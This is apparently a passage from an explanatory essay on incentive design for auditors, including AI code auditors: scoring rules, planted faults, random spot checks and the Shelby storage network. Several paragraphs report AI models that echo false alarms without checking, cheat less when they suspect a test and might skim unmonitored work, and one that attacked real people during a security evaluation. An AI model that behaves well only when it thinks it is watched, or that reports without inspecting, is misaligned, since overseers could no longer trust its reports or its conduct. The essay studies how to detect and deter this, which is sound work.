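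Language-model auditors sometimes report without checking. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes an auditor placed at the end of a chain of agents. The auditor was told that there might not be a defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. In chains of Claude models, it blamed someone in 62.6% of the episodes that had no defect but in which another agent had raised a false alarm, and in only 40.4% of the episodes with a real defect. When no other agent had raised an alarm, it made almost no accusations. We can't tell from these figures whether better pay would have helped, because a model may also repeat alarms when it can't check for itself.

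### What an inspection is worth

Suppose for now that the firm tests every change and pays A times the score, where A is the *payment scale*. An inspection costs the auditor c. The value of inspecting is the expected rise in score:

rise = expected score after inspecting − expected score from reporting the usual fault rate.

The auditor gains by inspecting if A × rise exceeds c.

With a 10% fault rate, an auditor that always reports 0.10 has an average Brier score of 0.91. If inspection always reveals whether there is a fault, an auditor that inspects can report 0 or 1 and score 1 every time. Inspecting therefore raises the average score by 0.09. For the extra pay to exceed the inspection cost c, the scale that converts score into pay must exceed c/0.09, or about 11c.

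At a 1% fault rate, the lazy auditor reports 0.01 and scores 0.9901 on average. Reading a change takes as much work as before but now raises the average score by only 0.0099, so the scale must exceed about 101c.

Real inspections make mistakes. Suppose that, at the 10% fault rate, reading the code catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes. The auditor then flags 12.5% of all changes, and 64% of those are faulty. Of the changes it doesn't flag, 2.3% are faulty. The expected rise is

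0.125 × (0.64 − 0.10)² + 0.875 × (0.023 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.042,

so the scale must exceed about 24c. This is the same quantity as the resolution in Murphy's split of the Brier score. At a 1% fault rate, the same inspection raises the score by only 0.001, and the scale must exceed about 980c. Most flags are then false alarms, so a flag lifts the auditor's belief only to 0.14.

High scales are expensive if the firm pays the unadjusted Brier score. At a scale of 11.1c, the lazy auditor earns about 10.1c per change without inspecting anything. The firm could subtract 0.91 from every score, which would bring the lazy auditor's average pay to zero without changing the incentives. But the auditor would then owe the firm 8c whenever a change it had rated 0.10 proved faulty, and few contractors would accept that. The subtraction is harmless in training, because a training reward can be negative. The important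 quantity in training is the weight of the score relative to any penalty for computing time.

### Scores designed to reward effort

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the proper score that most increases the auditor's expected payment from inspecting when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without these bounds, a principal could increase the incentive indefinitely by multiplying the payments. Maximising the increase also suits a principal that doesn't know the inspection cost c, because a larger increase makes inspection worthwhile at a wider range of costs.

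The best score depends only on the usual fault rate, b, and not on what the inspection might reveal. At b = 0.10 it can take this form:

- A report above 0.10 pays 1 if the tests find a fault and 0 if they don't.
- A report below 0.10 pays 1/9 if the tests find no fault and 0 if they do.

An auditor that hasn't inspected expects to be paid 0.10 for either kind of report. One that has inspected perfectly expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.20, so a perfect inspection raises its expected pay by 0.10.

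A proper score is defined by a convex curve. A lazy auditor earns the curve's height at b, while a diligent one earns an average of its heights on either side of b. The principal therefore wants the curve to be as low as possible at b relative to its height elsewhere. Within the payment limits, the best curve is a V of two straight lines meeting at b. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so much of its bend does little to increase the difference in pay between diligent and lazy auditors.

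For an inspection that ends in a flag or a pass, and faults rarer than one in two, the formula of Li and colleagues reduces to

rise = b × (share of faults caught − share of sound changes flagged).

The table compares the two scores. The imperfect inspection is the one that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes.

| Fault rate | Inspection | Brier rise | Minimum Brier scale | Kinked rise | Minimum kinked scale |
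|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | perfect | 0.090 | 11c | 0.100 | 10c |
| 10% | imperfect | 0.042 | 24c | 0.075 | 13c |
| 1% | perfect | 0.0099 | 101c | 0.010 | 100c |
| 1% | imperfect | 0.0010 | 980c | 0.0075 | 133c |

The kink helps most when the inspection is imperfect, and it also lowers the average payment. At the minimum scale, a diligent auditor with a perfect inspection earns an average of 2c per change under the kinked score, at any fault rate. Under the Brier score, the same auditor would earn an average of 11c per change at a 10% fault rate and 101c at 1%.

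*Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) studies how to minimise expected pay when no payment may be negative. For a perfect inspection that costs the auditor c, the minimum is 2c. An auditor that passes everything without inspecting it loses only the payments for correct flags, so those must average at least c per item inspected. An auditor that flags everything loses only the payments for correct passes, so those must also average at least c. If a fraction b of items are faulty, the cheapest contract therefore pays c/b for a correct flag and c/(1 − b) for a correct pass. At b = 0.10, these payments are 10c and 1.11c, the same as the kinked score at its minimum scale. As faults become rarer, expected pay stays at 2c, but the payment for a correct flag rises, reaching 100c at a 1% fault rate.

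One drawback of the kinked score is that it pays the same for a report of 0.11 as for one of 0.99, so the firm learns only which side of b the belief lies on. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper score solves this with almost no loss. With 5% Brier and 95% kinked score, the rise for the imperfect inspection at a 10% fault rate is 0.073 instead of 0.075.

The kinked score also rewards only inspections that could move the auditor's belief across b. Suppose the auditor's belief is 0.64 after a first reading, and a second reading could move it to 0.90 or 0.30. Under the kinked score, the second reading adds nothing to the auditor's expected payment, because both beliefs are above b, which is 0.10 here. Under the Brier score at a scale of 24c, it adds about 2c. Li and colleagues cite Osband's 1989 result that a quadratic score is optimal for a forecaster that can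 keep refining its forecast.

The kink can also end up in the wrong place. If the fault rate rises to 20% while the kink stays at 0.10, an auditor can flag everything without reading it and earn 0.20 on average. With the imperfect inspection, it would earn 0.244. At a scale of 13c, that rise of 0.044 is too small to justify inspecting, so the auditor stops reading when faults become more common. Under the Brier score, inspecting would raise the average by 0.09 at the new fault rate.

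A principal that knows little about the inspection therefore has a reason to use an ordinary score. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) looks for scores that do best against the least favourable inspection in a known set, with a limit on expected payment. The quadratic score is optimal for some sets and the log score for others. Li and colleagues find that if the best kinked score would give a rise of x, the Brier score gives at least x². That can be a large loss, but no score chosen without knowing b beats the Brier score in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They also show that a firm with past records can estimate b from them with little loss of incentive.

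Li and colleagues began this work because of a problem with students grading one another's homework. Suppose a grading rubric has n elements, and careful reading reveals the correct mark for each with probability 1/n. If the teacher scores the student's marks on every element and averages the results, the reward for effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the student reads the homework and then chooses one element to be scored on, the reward for effort stays roughly constant as n grows, because the student will probably be sure of at least one mark.

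A firm could likewise let its auditor name the change it is surest about, but an auditor that reads changes one at a time could then stop after finding one obvious fault. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies agents that choose their effort task by task. One of its solutions is a threshold score, which pays only if the agent makes enough correct predictions. According to the paper, capping a total of proper scores, as a firm might cap a monthly bonus, can make the total improper.

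**Risk-averse auditors.** Liu and Saona extend the kinked score to an agent with a known degree of risk aversion. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best score still has its kink at the prior, and its payments depend only on the prior and the degree of risk aversion, which the principal has to know. Apart from special payments for reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of score keep such agents honest at every degree of risk aversion. One makes payments that don't depend on the report, and the other pays a fixed bonus when the outcome the agent called more likely occurs. When faults are rare, the bonus may give the auditor no reason to inspect. At a 1% fault rate, a change that the imperfect inspection flags is still 86% likely to be sound, so the auditor would call every change sound with or without reading it.

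### Hiring several auditors

If two auditors read the same change, the firm has to decide how much effort to ask of each and whether one auditor's pay should depend on the other's report. *Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2024) models a principal who randomly draws a combination of effort levels and privately tells each agent how much effort to make. Each agent then chooses how hard to work and reports what it finds. The principal makes a decision and pays each agent an amount, up to a fixed limit, that may depend on all the instructions and reports and on the eventual outcome.

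Cacciamani and colleagues prove that paying each agent based only on its own report and the outcome is suboptimal in some cases. In those cases, the principal has to coordinate the agents' efforts and link their pay. For example, two copies of one model may miss the same faults, so their findings agree more often than the faults alone would explain. Each copy's report is then evidence of whether the other did the inspection, and the principal can use that evidence by linking their pay. If the agents' findings are independent given the outcome, one agent's report adds no evidence about the other's inspection, and separate pay is optimal.

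To find the best mechanism, a principal has to choose how often to give each instruction and what to pay after it. The equations multiply these two unknowns together, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. The number of ways to disobey and misreport also grows exponentially. Cacciamani and colleagues replace each product with a single variable and bound the gain from each false report separately. This gives a linear program solvable in polynomial time for a fixed number of agents.

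They also give an algorithm for a principal that starts without knowing the agents' costs or the quality of their signals. It estimates what the agents' signals reveal, then the differences in their costs, and then commits to a nearly optimal mechanism. Over T rounds, its total loss compared with the best mechanism grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average loss per round approaches zero.

This result assumes that after each round the principal sees how much effort each agent chose. The firm in the running example can't see that directly, although logs of the files an AI auditor opened might serve as a rough substitute. Linked pay also makes each auditor's best choice depend on what the others do. If the payments are slightly wrong, honest work may stop being an equilibrium, and it is then hard to predict what the agents will do instead.

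### Planting faults

No choice of curve makes inspection worthwhile when faults are very rare. If payments must lie between 0 and B, the formula of Li and colleagues limits the expected gain from inspecting to B × b. A firm that can pay at most 100c per change therefore can't make inspection worthwhile once fewer than one change in 100 is faulty, even if the inspection is perfect. Successful audits may make faults rare by deterring them, which weakens the incentive to inspect. Researchers who study networks of paid checkers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which is about checking whether someone trained a model as claimed, concludes that a bounded reward for catching cheats doesn't solve it.

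The principal can instead raise the fault rate by planting faults. Rahman analysed this remedy in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), a working paper that became a 2012 article in the *American Economic Review*. In his opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

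The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. It works as follows:

1. The principal secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise.
2. The principal asks Robinson to monitor Friday with probability σ, without revealing Friday's instruction.
3. Robinson reports whether Friday worked.
4. If the principal asked Robinson to monitor, it pays him c/μ for reporting work when the instruction was to work, and c/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when the instruction was to shirk. A report that doesn't match the instruction earns nothing.
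5. Friday earns a payment only if his instruction was to work, Robinson's was to monitor, and Robinson reports that he worked.

If Robinson monitors, he earns μ × c/μ + (1 − μ) × c/(1 − μ) = 2c on average, or c after subtracting the cost of his effort. He also earns c on average if he skips monitoring and always guesses "work" or always guesses "shirk". Slightly higher payments therefore make monitoring his best choice. With μ = 0.9, the two payments are 1.11c and 10c, the same as under the kinked score at a 10% fault rate. Rahman's contract also provides the measured outcome, because the principal already knows what it told Friday to do.

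As μ approaches 1, Friday shirks less often, but the payment for catching him grows without limit. Rahman accepts this because he wants to know which arrangements are achievable with large enough payments. He also notes that the principal can avoid the loss from deliberate shirking by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as change the colour of his socks. In code, the equivalent might be an odd but harmless comment that the auditor has to mention. Mentioning it would prove that the auditor had read the file, but not that it had looked for faults.

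The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson his instruction. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) finds that monitoring is impossible in a chain of monitors who watch one another if neighbours can bribe each other and all rewards and punishments are bounded.

Organisations already plant faults. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on airport X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people judging image quality occasionally receive images whose quality is known. *Veritas* (2026) uses a language model to look for errors in grading programs and, as a control, ran it on one program written to be correct and another with a planted defect. A control like this can expose an auditor that doesn't work, but it creates no incentive unless the result affects the auditor's pay.

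Suppose the firm's natural fault rate is 1%, so its 1,000 monthly changes contain 10 faults. Adding 100 changes with planted faults raises the rate to 10% (110 of 1,100). For a perfect inspection, the minimum Brier scale then falls from 101c to 11c, and the largest payment under the kinked score falls from 100c to 10c. But the firm has to pay for 100 extra inspections, write convincing faults and keep them all from reaching customers.

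Ann's rule needs a change when real faults occur too. If the firm treats every change without a planted fault as sound, an auditor that finds a real fault loses its pay by reporting it. An auditor that can tell planted faults from real ones would therefore report only the planted ones. To prevent this, the firm has to test flagged changes that contain no planted fault and pay according to the result.

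### Forced errors in verification networks

TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation on the Ethereum blockchain, uses the same remedy among strangers. A *solver* performs a calculation for a fee, and anyone can act as a *verifier* and challenge the answer. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) reject paying verifiers just for checking, because nothing would ensure that they check properly. Rewarding them for finding errors also fails if they expect no errors. TrueBit therefore sometimes forces a solver to submit a wrong answer. It pays the solver for the error and penalises it for a correct answer. Verifiers who catch a forced error win a jackpot.

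The jackpot has to be enormous, so people will look for ways to win it without checking anything. Forced errors must look random to verifiers, and solvers must have no reason to reveal which errors were forced or to falsely claim that an error was forced. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel". *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) later proposed replacing both the forced errors and the jackpot.

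*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) considers deliberate mistakes in a related kind of network, which accepts a batch of transactions unless someone challenges it. Probably only some operators, such as those belonging to the network's own foundation, would make mistakes on purpose, so checkers might inspect only their batches. Someone would also have to cover the deposits these operators lose when they are caught. An alternative is to hide small rewards that only a proper search would find. These rewards would pay checkers even when every operator is honest.

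### Whether AI auditors can recognise planted faults

Planted faults create an incentive to inspect everything only if the auditor can't easily pick them out. Suppose an auditor recognises 90 of the firm's 100 planted faults at a glance, perhaps because they all came from the same template. The other 1,010 changes contain 20 faults, a rate of about 2%. To make those changes worth inspecting, the largest payment must be about 50c instead of 10c.

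Recent models often suspect they are being tested, and the suspicion can affect what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

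In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the experiment didn't test auditors. But an auditor that also behaved better when it thought it was being tested would read carefully when it suspected a planted fault and might skim the rest.

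The remedy can still work when the auditor suspects that any change might contain a planted fault, because the auditor then has a reason to read every change, as the firm wants. It fails when the auditor can tell planted faults from real ones, and models can be poor at a similar distinction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and justified this with invalid arguments.

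A firm can measure how well its auditor tells planted faults from natural ones. It could reintroduce real faults that programmers had already fixed, then compare the auditor's catch rate for these with its catch rate for natural faults of the same kind that the hidden tests later reveal. A much higher rate for the planted faults would suggest that the auditor recognises them. No other agent should warn the auditor about the planted faults, since the auditors in *Audit Without Verification* rarely raised an alarm on their own.

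## Checking only a random sample of the reports

Hidden tests are expensive, so suppose the firm can afford to run them on only about 100 of the month's 1,000 changes. Before the auditor reports anything, the firm fixes a check probability of π = 0.10. Once a report is in, the firm makes a random draw and tests the change with probability π. It pays S(r, y)/π for a tested report, which is ten times the ordinary score, and nothing for an untested one. The auditor can then expect

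π × (expected score)/π + (1 − π) × 0 = expected score,

which is what it would expect if the firm tested everything. With q = 0.3, an honest report earns an average of 7.9 if the firm tests the change, and 0.79 overall. A report of 0.1 earns 7.5 and 0.75, so honesty is still the only best report. Zhou and colleagues use this reweighting, known as inverse-propensity weighting, to pay agents whose claims they verify only occasionally.

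If every change has the same π, dividing by π only scales the pay and doesn't change the auditor's best report. The division matters when the firm tests some kinds of change more often than others. Suppose it tests half of the changes to payment code and one in twenty of the changes to documentation. Without the division, the same improvement in a report would raise the auditor's expected pay ten times as much for payment code as for documentation, and the auditor might inspect only payment code.

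Dividing the score by π also keeps it large enough to pay for inspections, since the auditor bears the cost c on every change, tested or not. With a 10% fault rate and a perfect inspection, the kinked score's minimum payment for a correct flag is 10c if every change is tested, but 100c if only 10% are (π = 0.10). If no payment can exceed B and the fault rate is b, random testing lowers the limit on the expected gain from inspecting from B × b to π × B × b, which is especially small when both checks and faults are rare.

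### Noise in the auditor's pay

Reweighting leaves the average pay alone but makes it much less predictable. If F is the payment under full testing, Zhou and colleagues show that the reweighted payment has variance

(average of F²)/π − (average of F)².

For an honest report with q = 0.3, the variance rises from 0.034 under full testing to 5.95 at π = 0.10, a factor of 177. Most of the increase comes only from whether the firm happened to run the tests. The firm can remove this part without changing expected pay by paying a fixed amount k for every report and adding (S − k)/π for the tested ones. The variance is lowest when k equals the average score. It is then exactly 1/π times the variance under full testing, or 0.34 in this example. The amount k must not depend on the report, or the auditor could raise it by misreporting.

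The difference is large enough to determine whether the firm can learn anything from a month's pay. Under full testing, the careful auditor in the earlier table averages only 0.0225 more than the one that always reports 0.10. At π = 0.10 with no fixed part, random selection alone gives the careful auditor's monthly average a standard deviation of 0.09, four times that gap. With k = 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.016 for a monthly average and about 0.005 for a yearly one.

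Zhou and colleagues held agents' reports fixed and replayed the random checks at different rates. At a 10% rate, the variance of the payments was 15.4 times its level under full checking in a web-search task and 30.1 times in a database-diagnosis task. Each round had six agents, and in more than half of the rounds none of them was checked. Because the reports were fixed, the replay can't show whether a language model would learn to report honestly from such sparse rewards. In training, noisier rewards generally mean that the model needs more audits to learn that honest reports earn higher rewards.

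Checking only a random sample of reports adds noise to the auditor's pay, which matters to a risk-averse auditor but not to a risk-neutral one. Paying by lottery still works for a risk-averse auditor if untested changes win no prize, because testing each change with probability π only multiplies every report's chance of winning by π.

### Draws that depend on the report or the outcome

A firm may want to test suspicious changes more often. Suppose it tests 30% of the changes that the auditor rates above 0.20 and 5% of the rest. With the careful auditor, this again means about 100 tests a month. If the firm divides every score by the average rate of 0.10, it overpays for high reports and underpays for low ones. An auditor with q = 0.025 then expects 0.49 from an honest report and 2.82 from a report of 0.21, so it flags every change.

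The bias reverses if the firm pays a fixed fee and subtracts the penalty (r − y)²/0.10 on tested changes. An auditor with q = 0.3 expects to lose 0.63 by reporting honestly and 0.11 by reporting 0.20, so it understates its suspicion to make a test less likely.

Dividing each score by the rate at which the firm tested reports in that range, 0.30 or 0.05, restores the right expected score. But scores are then noisier in the range tested less often, which gives a risk-averse auditor a reason to prefer the other range. And if the firm never tests reports in some range, division can't correct the incentive, because those reports earn the same whatever they state. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by setting each check probability from information available before the report, then using fresh randomness after the report to decide whether to check. They also check agents that the system didn't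 select.

Sampling that depends on the outcome is harder to correct for, because the firm rarely knows how strong the dependence is. Suppose the firm tests changes after customers complain, and so tests half of the faulty changes and a tenth of the sound ones. An auditor who thinks a change is faulty with probability q = 0.3 expects a 0.15 chance that it is faulty and gets tested, and a 0.07 chance that it is sound and gets tested. If the firm divides every score by the same number, the auditor's best report is 0.15/0.22, or 0.68, instead of 0.3.

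*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar requirements for estimating the quality of AI agents' work from a random audit. Each piece of work must be drawn independently, with a known probability above zero, and the people who label the sample must label it correctly. The estimate then doesn't depend on any theory of how automated judges make mistakes. When the sample is used to set an auditor's pay, the auditor must also be unable to predict the draw, or it will inspect only the changes it expects the firm to test. The same rules apply to human auditors, such as those in Gujarat, where a second team checked the auditors' pollution readings by remeasuring a random sample of factories.

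### Shelby, where the auditors audit one another

The firm in the running example can at least run its own tests. In a network with no central operator, the only available auditors may be the companies whose work needs auditing. Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, work out the incentives in one such network. Shelby, which Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto designed, splits customers' files into chunks of about a megabyte and pays independent storage providers to keep them. Each provider is both an audited agent and an auditor. In simplified form, an audit works like this:

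1. Public randomness picks a chunk. Its provider has to send the other providers a short cryptographic proof that it still holds the chunk.
2. Each of the others reports "pass" or "fail" to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It earns a reward w for each "pass".
3. The audited provider earns its storage fee only if more than half of its auditors report "pass".
4. The blockchain selects each "pass" for inspection with probability π. The auditor must then produce the proof it received, and pays a penalty t if it can't.

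Without step 4, an auditor always earns more by reporting "pass" than "fail", whatever it found. An audit costs c and wouldn't change the report, so nobody does one. Storage also costs money, and providers pass whether or not they store the files, so nobody stores them. Crystal and colleagues prove that in the only equilibrium without randomised choices, nobody stores anything, nobody audits, and everyone reports "pass", so the providers collect full pay and the customers lose their files.

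Inspections change this. Let f be the natural failure rate, the chance that a provider that does store its data nevertheless sends a bad proof, for instance because of a hardware fault. An honest auditor earns the reward only when the proof is good, so it expects (1 − f)w − c. A lazy auditor reports "pass" without looking. When the proof was good, it still earns w, because it can pass on the proof it received if the blockchain asks. When the proof was bad, it expects (1 − π)w − πt. Laziness saves c on every audit but risks the penalty on a fraction f of them, so honest auditing is at least as good if

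t ≥ ((1 − π)/π)w + c/(fπ).

The first term is enough to deter an auditor from reporting "pass" when it knows the proof is bad, and the second makes it worthwhile for the auditor to check the proof.

The theorem has two other conditions. The reward w must be at least c/(1 − f), so that honest auditing pays at least as well as reporting "fail" every time without looking, and the storage fee must cover the cost of storage. Crystal and colleagues state that under all three conditions, the unique equilibrium is for everyone to store and audit honestly.

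The uniqueness claim needs an extra assumption. According to the proof, a provider that isn't storing would gain by starting to store, but this is true only if the others would notice. Suppose all providers choose at once and each expects the rest to skip their audits and report "fail". Storing then earns nothing, auditing finds nothing, and a false "pass" risks the penalty, so no provider gains by changing only its own behavior. This bad equilibrium disappears if auditors react to the proofs they receive. Providers also have less reason to settle on it than on the bad equilibrium without inspections, since here they all earn zero.

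### Why the penalty depends on the failure rate

Crystal and colleagues give rough figures from Shelby's engineers. The blockchain inspects one "pass" in 5,000, so π = 0.0002. The reward w is $5 × 10⁻⁷ and the cost c is $10⁻⁷. If f is 1%, the first term of the bound is $0.0025 and the second is $0.05. A penalty of about five cents is therefore enough, and Shelby's penalty is at least $1,000.

The second term has a simple interpretation. An inspection exposes a lazy auditor only if it falls on one of the bad proofs, which happens once in 1/(fπ) audits. At f = 1%, that is once in 500,000 audits, during which the lazy auditor saves five cents. As failures become rarer, the savings between penalties grow without limit:

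| Natural failure rate f | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $5,000 |

Shelby's $1,000 penalty is therefore large enough as long as at least one proof in two million fails. If no proof ever failed, no penalty would be large enough, because an inspection could never expose a lazy auditor. This is the verifier's dilemma again, except that natural failures serve the same purpose as planted faults. If failures became too rare, the network could keep its auditors attentive by having some providers send bad proofs on purpose.

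Crystal and colleagues instead emphasise an auditor that reports "pass" with no proof. It gains $5 × 10⁻⁷ and faces an expected penalty of $0.20, which is 400,000 times as much. This ratio applies when the auditor knows of a failure and lies about it. The ratio for an auditor that skips the audit is smaller by a factor that depends on the failure rate f, but at a 1% failure rate the expected penalty is still about 20,000 times the cost of an audit.

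Shelby inspects only "pass" reports, so its checks do depend on the report. It doesn't need to verify a "fail" before payment because a "fail" earns the auditor nothing. A false "fail" could still hurt the provider, but the majority rule gives some protection, and a provider with failed audits gets additional checks directly on the blockchain. A hostile majority can cost an honest provider its fee but can't have it fined, because only missing cryptographic proofs can trigger a penalty.

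### Coalitions of providers

The equilibrium result covers one provider changing its behaviour alone, but several might cheat together. Crystal and colleagues consider coalitions of fewer than half the providers. Providers outside the coalition then hold a majority in every vote, so a member that doesn't store its data loses its storage fee. The members can save only the cost of auditing one another.

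If the members can bind themselves in advance, they skip their internal audits, report "pass", and promise to supply a proof whenever the blockchain inspects one of those reports. With m members, their joint gain is at most m² × c. For 40 providers at Shelby's estimated costs, that is $0.00016 per round of audits, and the data remains stored. If the members can't bind themselves, a member that reported "pass" without a proof depends on another member to produce one later, and the other member has no reason of its own to do so. Crystal and colleagues prove that in this case, every joint deviation leaves at least one member no better off than honesty would.

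A small change to the protocol extends this stronger result to coalitions that can bind themselves. Along with its report, each auditor publishes a *vector commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the proofs it has received. If the blockchain inspects a "pass", the auditor must show a proof that matches the fingerprint. A proof obtained after the report won't match. The commitment adds a fixed number of bytes to each report and uses a technique Shelby already has.

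The same idea could help the software firm. If its auditor filed a fingerprint of its working notes with each report, it would have to write the notes before learning which changes the firm would test. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the inspection behind the notes was any good.

The guarantees depend on a simplified model with a single period, which leaves out reputation and retaliation. The model also assumes that inspections are always accurate and that each player has one identity. In practice, one company could register as many separate providers and hold a hidden majority. Shelby requires deposits to discourage this, but the analysis doesn't measure how well they work. Honest auditing is only an equilibrium, and Crystal and colleagues leave open whether a mechanism could make it a dominant strategy.

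The model also has every provider audit every other, but the real network uses smaller committees. A coalition with 40% of the providers would hold a majority in about a fifth of randomly drawn committees of 15. The coalition could approve missing data in those committees, although each false "pass" would still risk the penalty.

The paper discloses that Goren works for Aptos Labs on Shelby. Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, an investor in Aptos, and Crystal did part of the work as an intern at a16z crypto, which also reviewed a draft for compliance. Readers can check the proofs themselves, but the figures that make the margins look comfortable come from the project's own engineers.

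### Which reports to check

Shelby inspects every "pass" at the same rate, which wastes checks when some false reports are more profitable than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal that pays agents according to what they claim about themselves. One example is a US benefit programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only a fraction of the applications. The principal announces the probability that it will check each possible claim. A check reveals the truth, and the principal penalizes the agent if the claim was false.

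Suppose a firm pays coding agents 1, 2 or 4 for each task they label small, medium or large, and deducts 8 for each false label it catches. An agent with a small task earns 1 by labelling it honestly. If the firm checks a random 3/8 of the "large" labels, a false one earns 4 − (3/8) × 8 = 1 on average. If it checks 1/8 of the "medium" labels, a false one earns 2 − (1/8) × 8 = 1 on average. At rates just above these, a false label earns less on average than an honest one. The firm never needs to check "small" labels, because nobody gains by falsely claiming that a task is small.

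Das and colleagues call this *equalising*. The principal makes all the profitable lies equally unattractive, because any further check on one claim would be more useful on another. If 600 tasks are actually small, 300 medium and 100 large, the firm needs about 75 checks a month with equalising. Checking every report at the rate needed to deter false "large" labels would take 375. When a check costs more than the lie it prevents, the best policy may let some agents lie. Heavier penalties can replace checks, since doubling the penalty lets the principal halve the check probabilities without changing agents' behaviour.

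If the number of checks is capped, having enough for honest agents doesn't guarantee honesty. Das and colleagues judge each policy by its worst equilibrium, because a principal shouldn't count on agents to settle on the one it prefers. Suppose every agent labels its task "large" and the firm can make only 250 checks. Each label then has a 1/4 chance of being checked, and a false "large" earns 4 − (1/4) × 8 = 2, at least as much as any honest small or medium label. No agent gains by switching to an honest label, so labeling every task "large" is an equilibrium under any policy with 250 checks or fewer. In general, the largest number of checks that allows this equilibrium is the number of agents times the pay gap between the top two claims, divided by the penalty for falsely making the top claim.

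With a larger budget, the firm can rule out the bad equilibrium by promising to concentrate its checks on "large" labels if there are suspiciously many. Normally it won't have to do this, so it will still make only about 75 checks. If the firm instead pays for each check and has no cap, Das and colleagues find that adjusting the checks to the pattern of reports is no better than checking at fixed rates, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

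These results apply better to statements of fact than to probabilities. A check can prove that an agent mislabelled a task or never ran a test it claimed to have run. For probabilities, the principal has to rely on scores averaged over many reports, because a single test result can't prove that the agent misreported.

### Using stated confidence to choose the checks

Testing only the changes that the auditor passed with the least confidence can find fewer faults than testing a random sample, because the auditor may be confident about changes whose faults it can't recognise. Suppose the auditor passed 900 changes. It gave 500 of them a fault probability of 0.05, and 20 of those are faulty. It gave the other 400 a probability of 0.01, but 32 of those have a kind of fault it can't recognise. The firm can expect to find 4 faults if it tests 100 changes from the less confident group, and about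 6 if it tests a random 100 from all 900.

Ranking reports by confidence does worse than random checking when the auditor is most confident where it is most often wrong. It also makes it easy for the auditor to hide a fault by stating more confidence. And because the firm never checks the confident reports, it can't use reweighting to estimate how many faults they contain.

A safer approach is to sort the reports into groups by confidence, then check a random sample from each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests this on answers by GPT-5.5 to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on which the model's true accuracy was 80.54%. The accuracy estimates showed almost no bias at any number of checks, but their precision depended on how the checks were divided among the groups. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group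 got the same number and 2.46 when each got a number proportional to its size. The theoretically best division, which requires knowing in advance how much accuracy varies within each group, reduced the error only slightly more, to 2.41.

For comparison, the standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for 200 checks drawn at random with no grouping. Grouping by confidence therefore reduced the error a little when each group's share of the checks matched its size, but made it much larger when every group got an equal share. Most answers fell into a few groups, so equal shares put too many checks in the small ones.

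A principal can also vary how often it checks over time. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that repeatedly gives one resource, free of charge, to whichever agent reports the greatest need. The planner can check the winner's true need, and permanently excludes any agent it catches lying. Exclusion is a stronger deterrent when the agent expects to gain more in future, so the planner sets the probability of a check at roughly one divided by that expected gain. Checks become more frequent near the end, when the agent has little left to lose, because a small chance of exclusion no longer outweighs what it could win by lying once.

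Over T rounds, the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound on the number of checks. The planner has to use possibly dishonest reports to estimate each agent's future gains. Dai and colleagues let agents flag estimates that look wrong, and design the rules so that agents benefit from doing so. The rules don't guarantee exact honesty, but dishonest reports have only a small effect on the total benefit. If an auditor's reward is future work, it may make sense by the same reasoning to check the auditor more often when the firm is about to replace it.

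### Spot checks of language-model agents

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tests spot checks on two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A "Trader" proposes a financial position and makes four claims about it, including its purpose and whether its risk is within the limit. A "Risk Manager" approves or rejects the proposal. Before deciding, it has a set probability of checking some of the claims against the truth, and these checks are always accurate. The Trader gains V from an approval and loses L if a check exposes a false claim.

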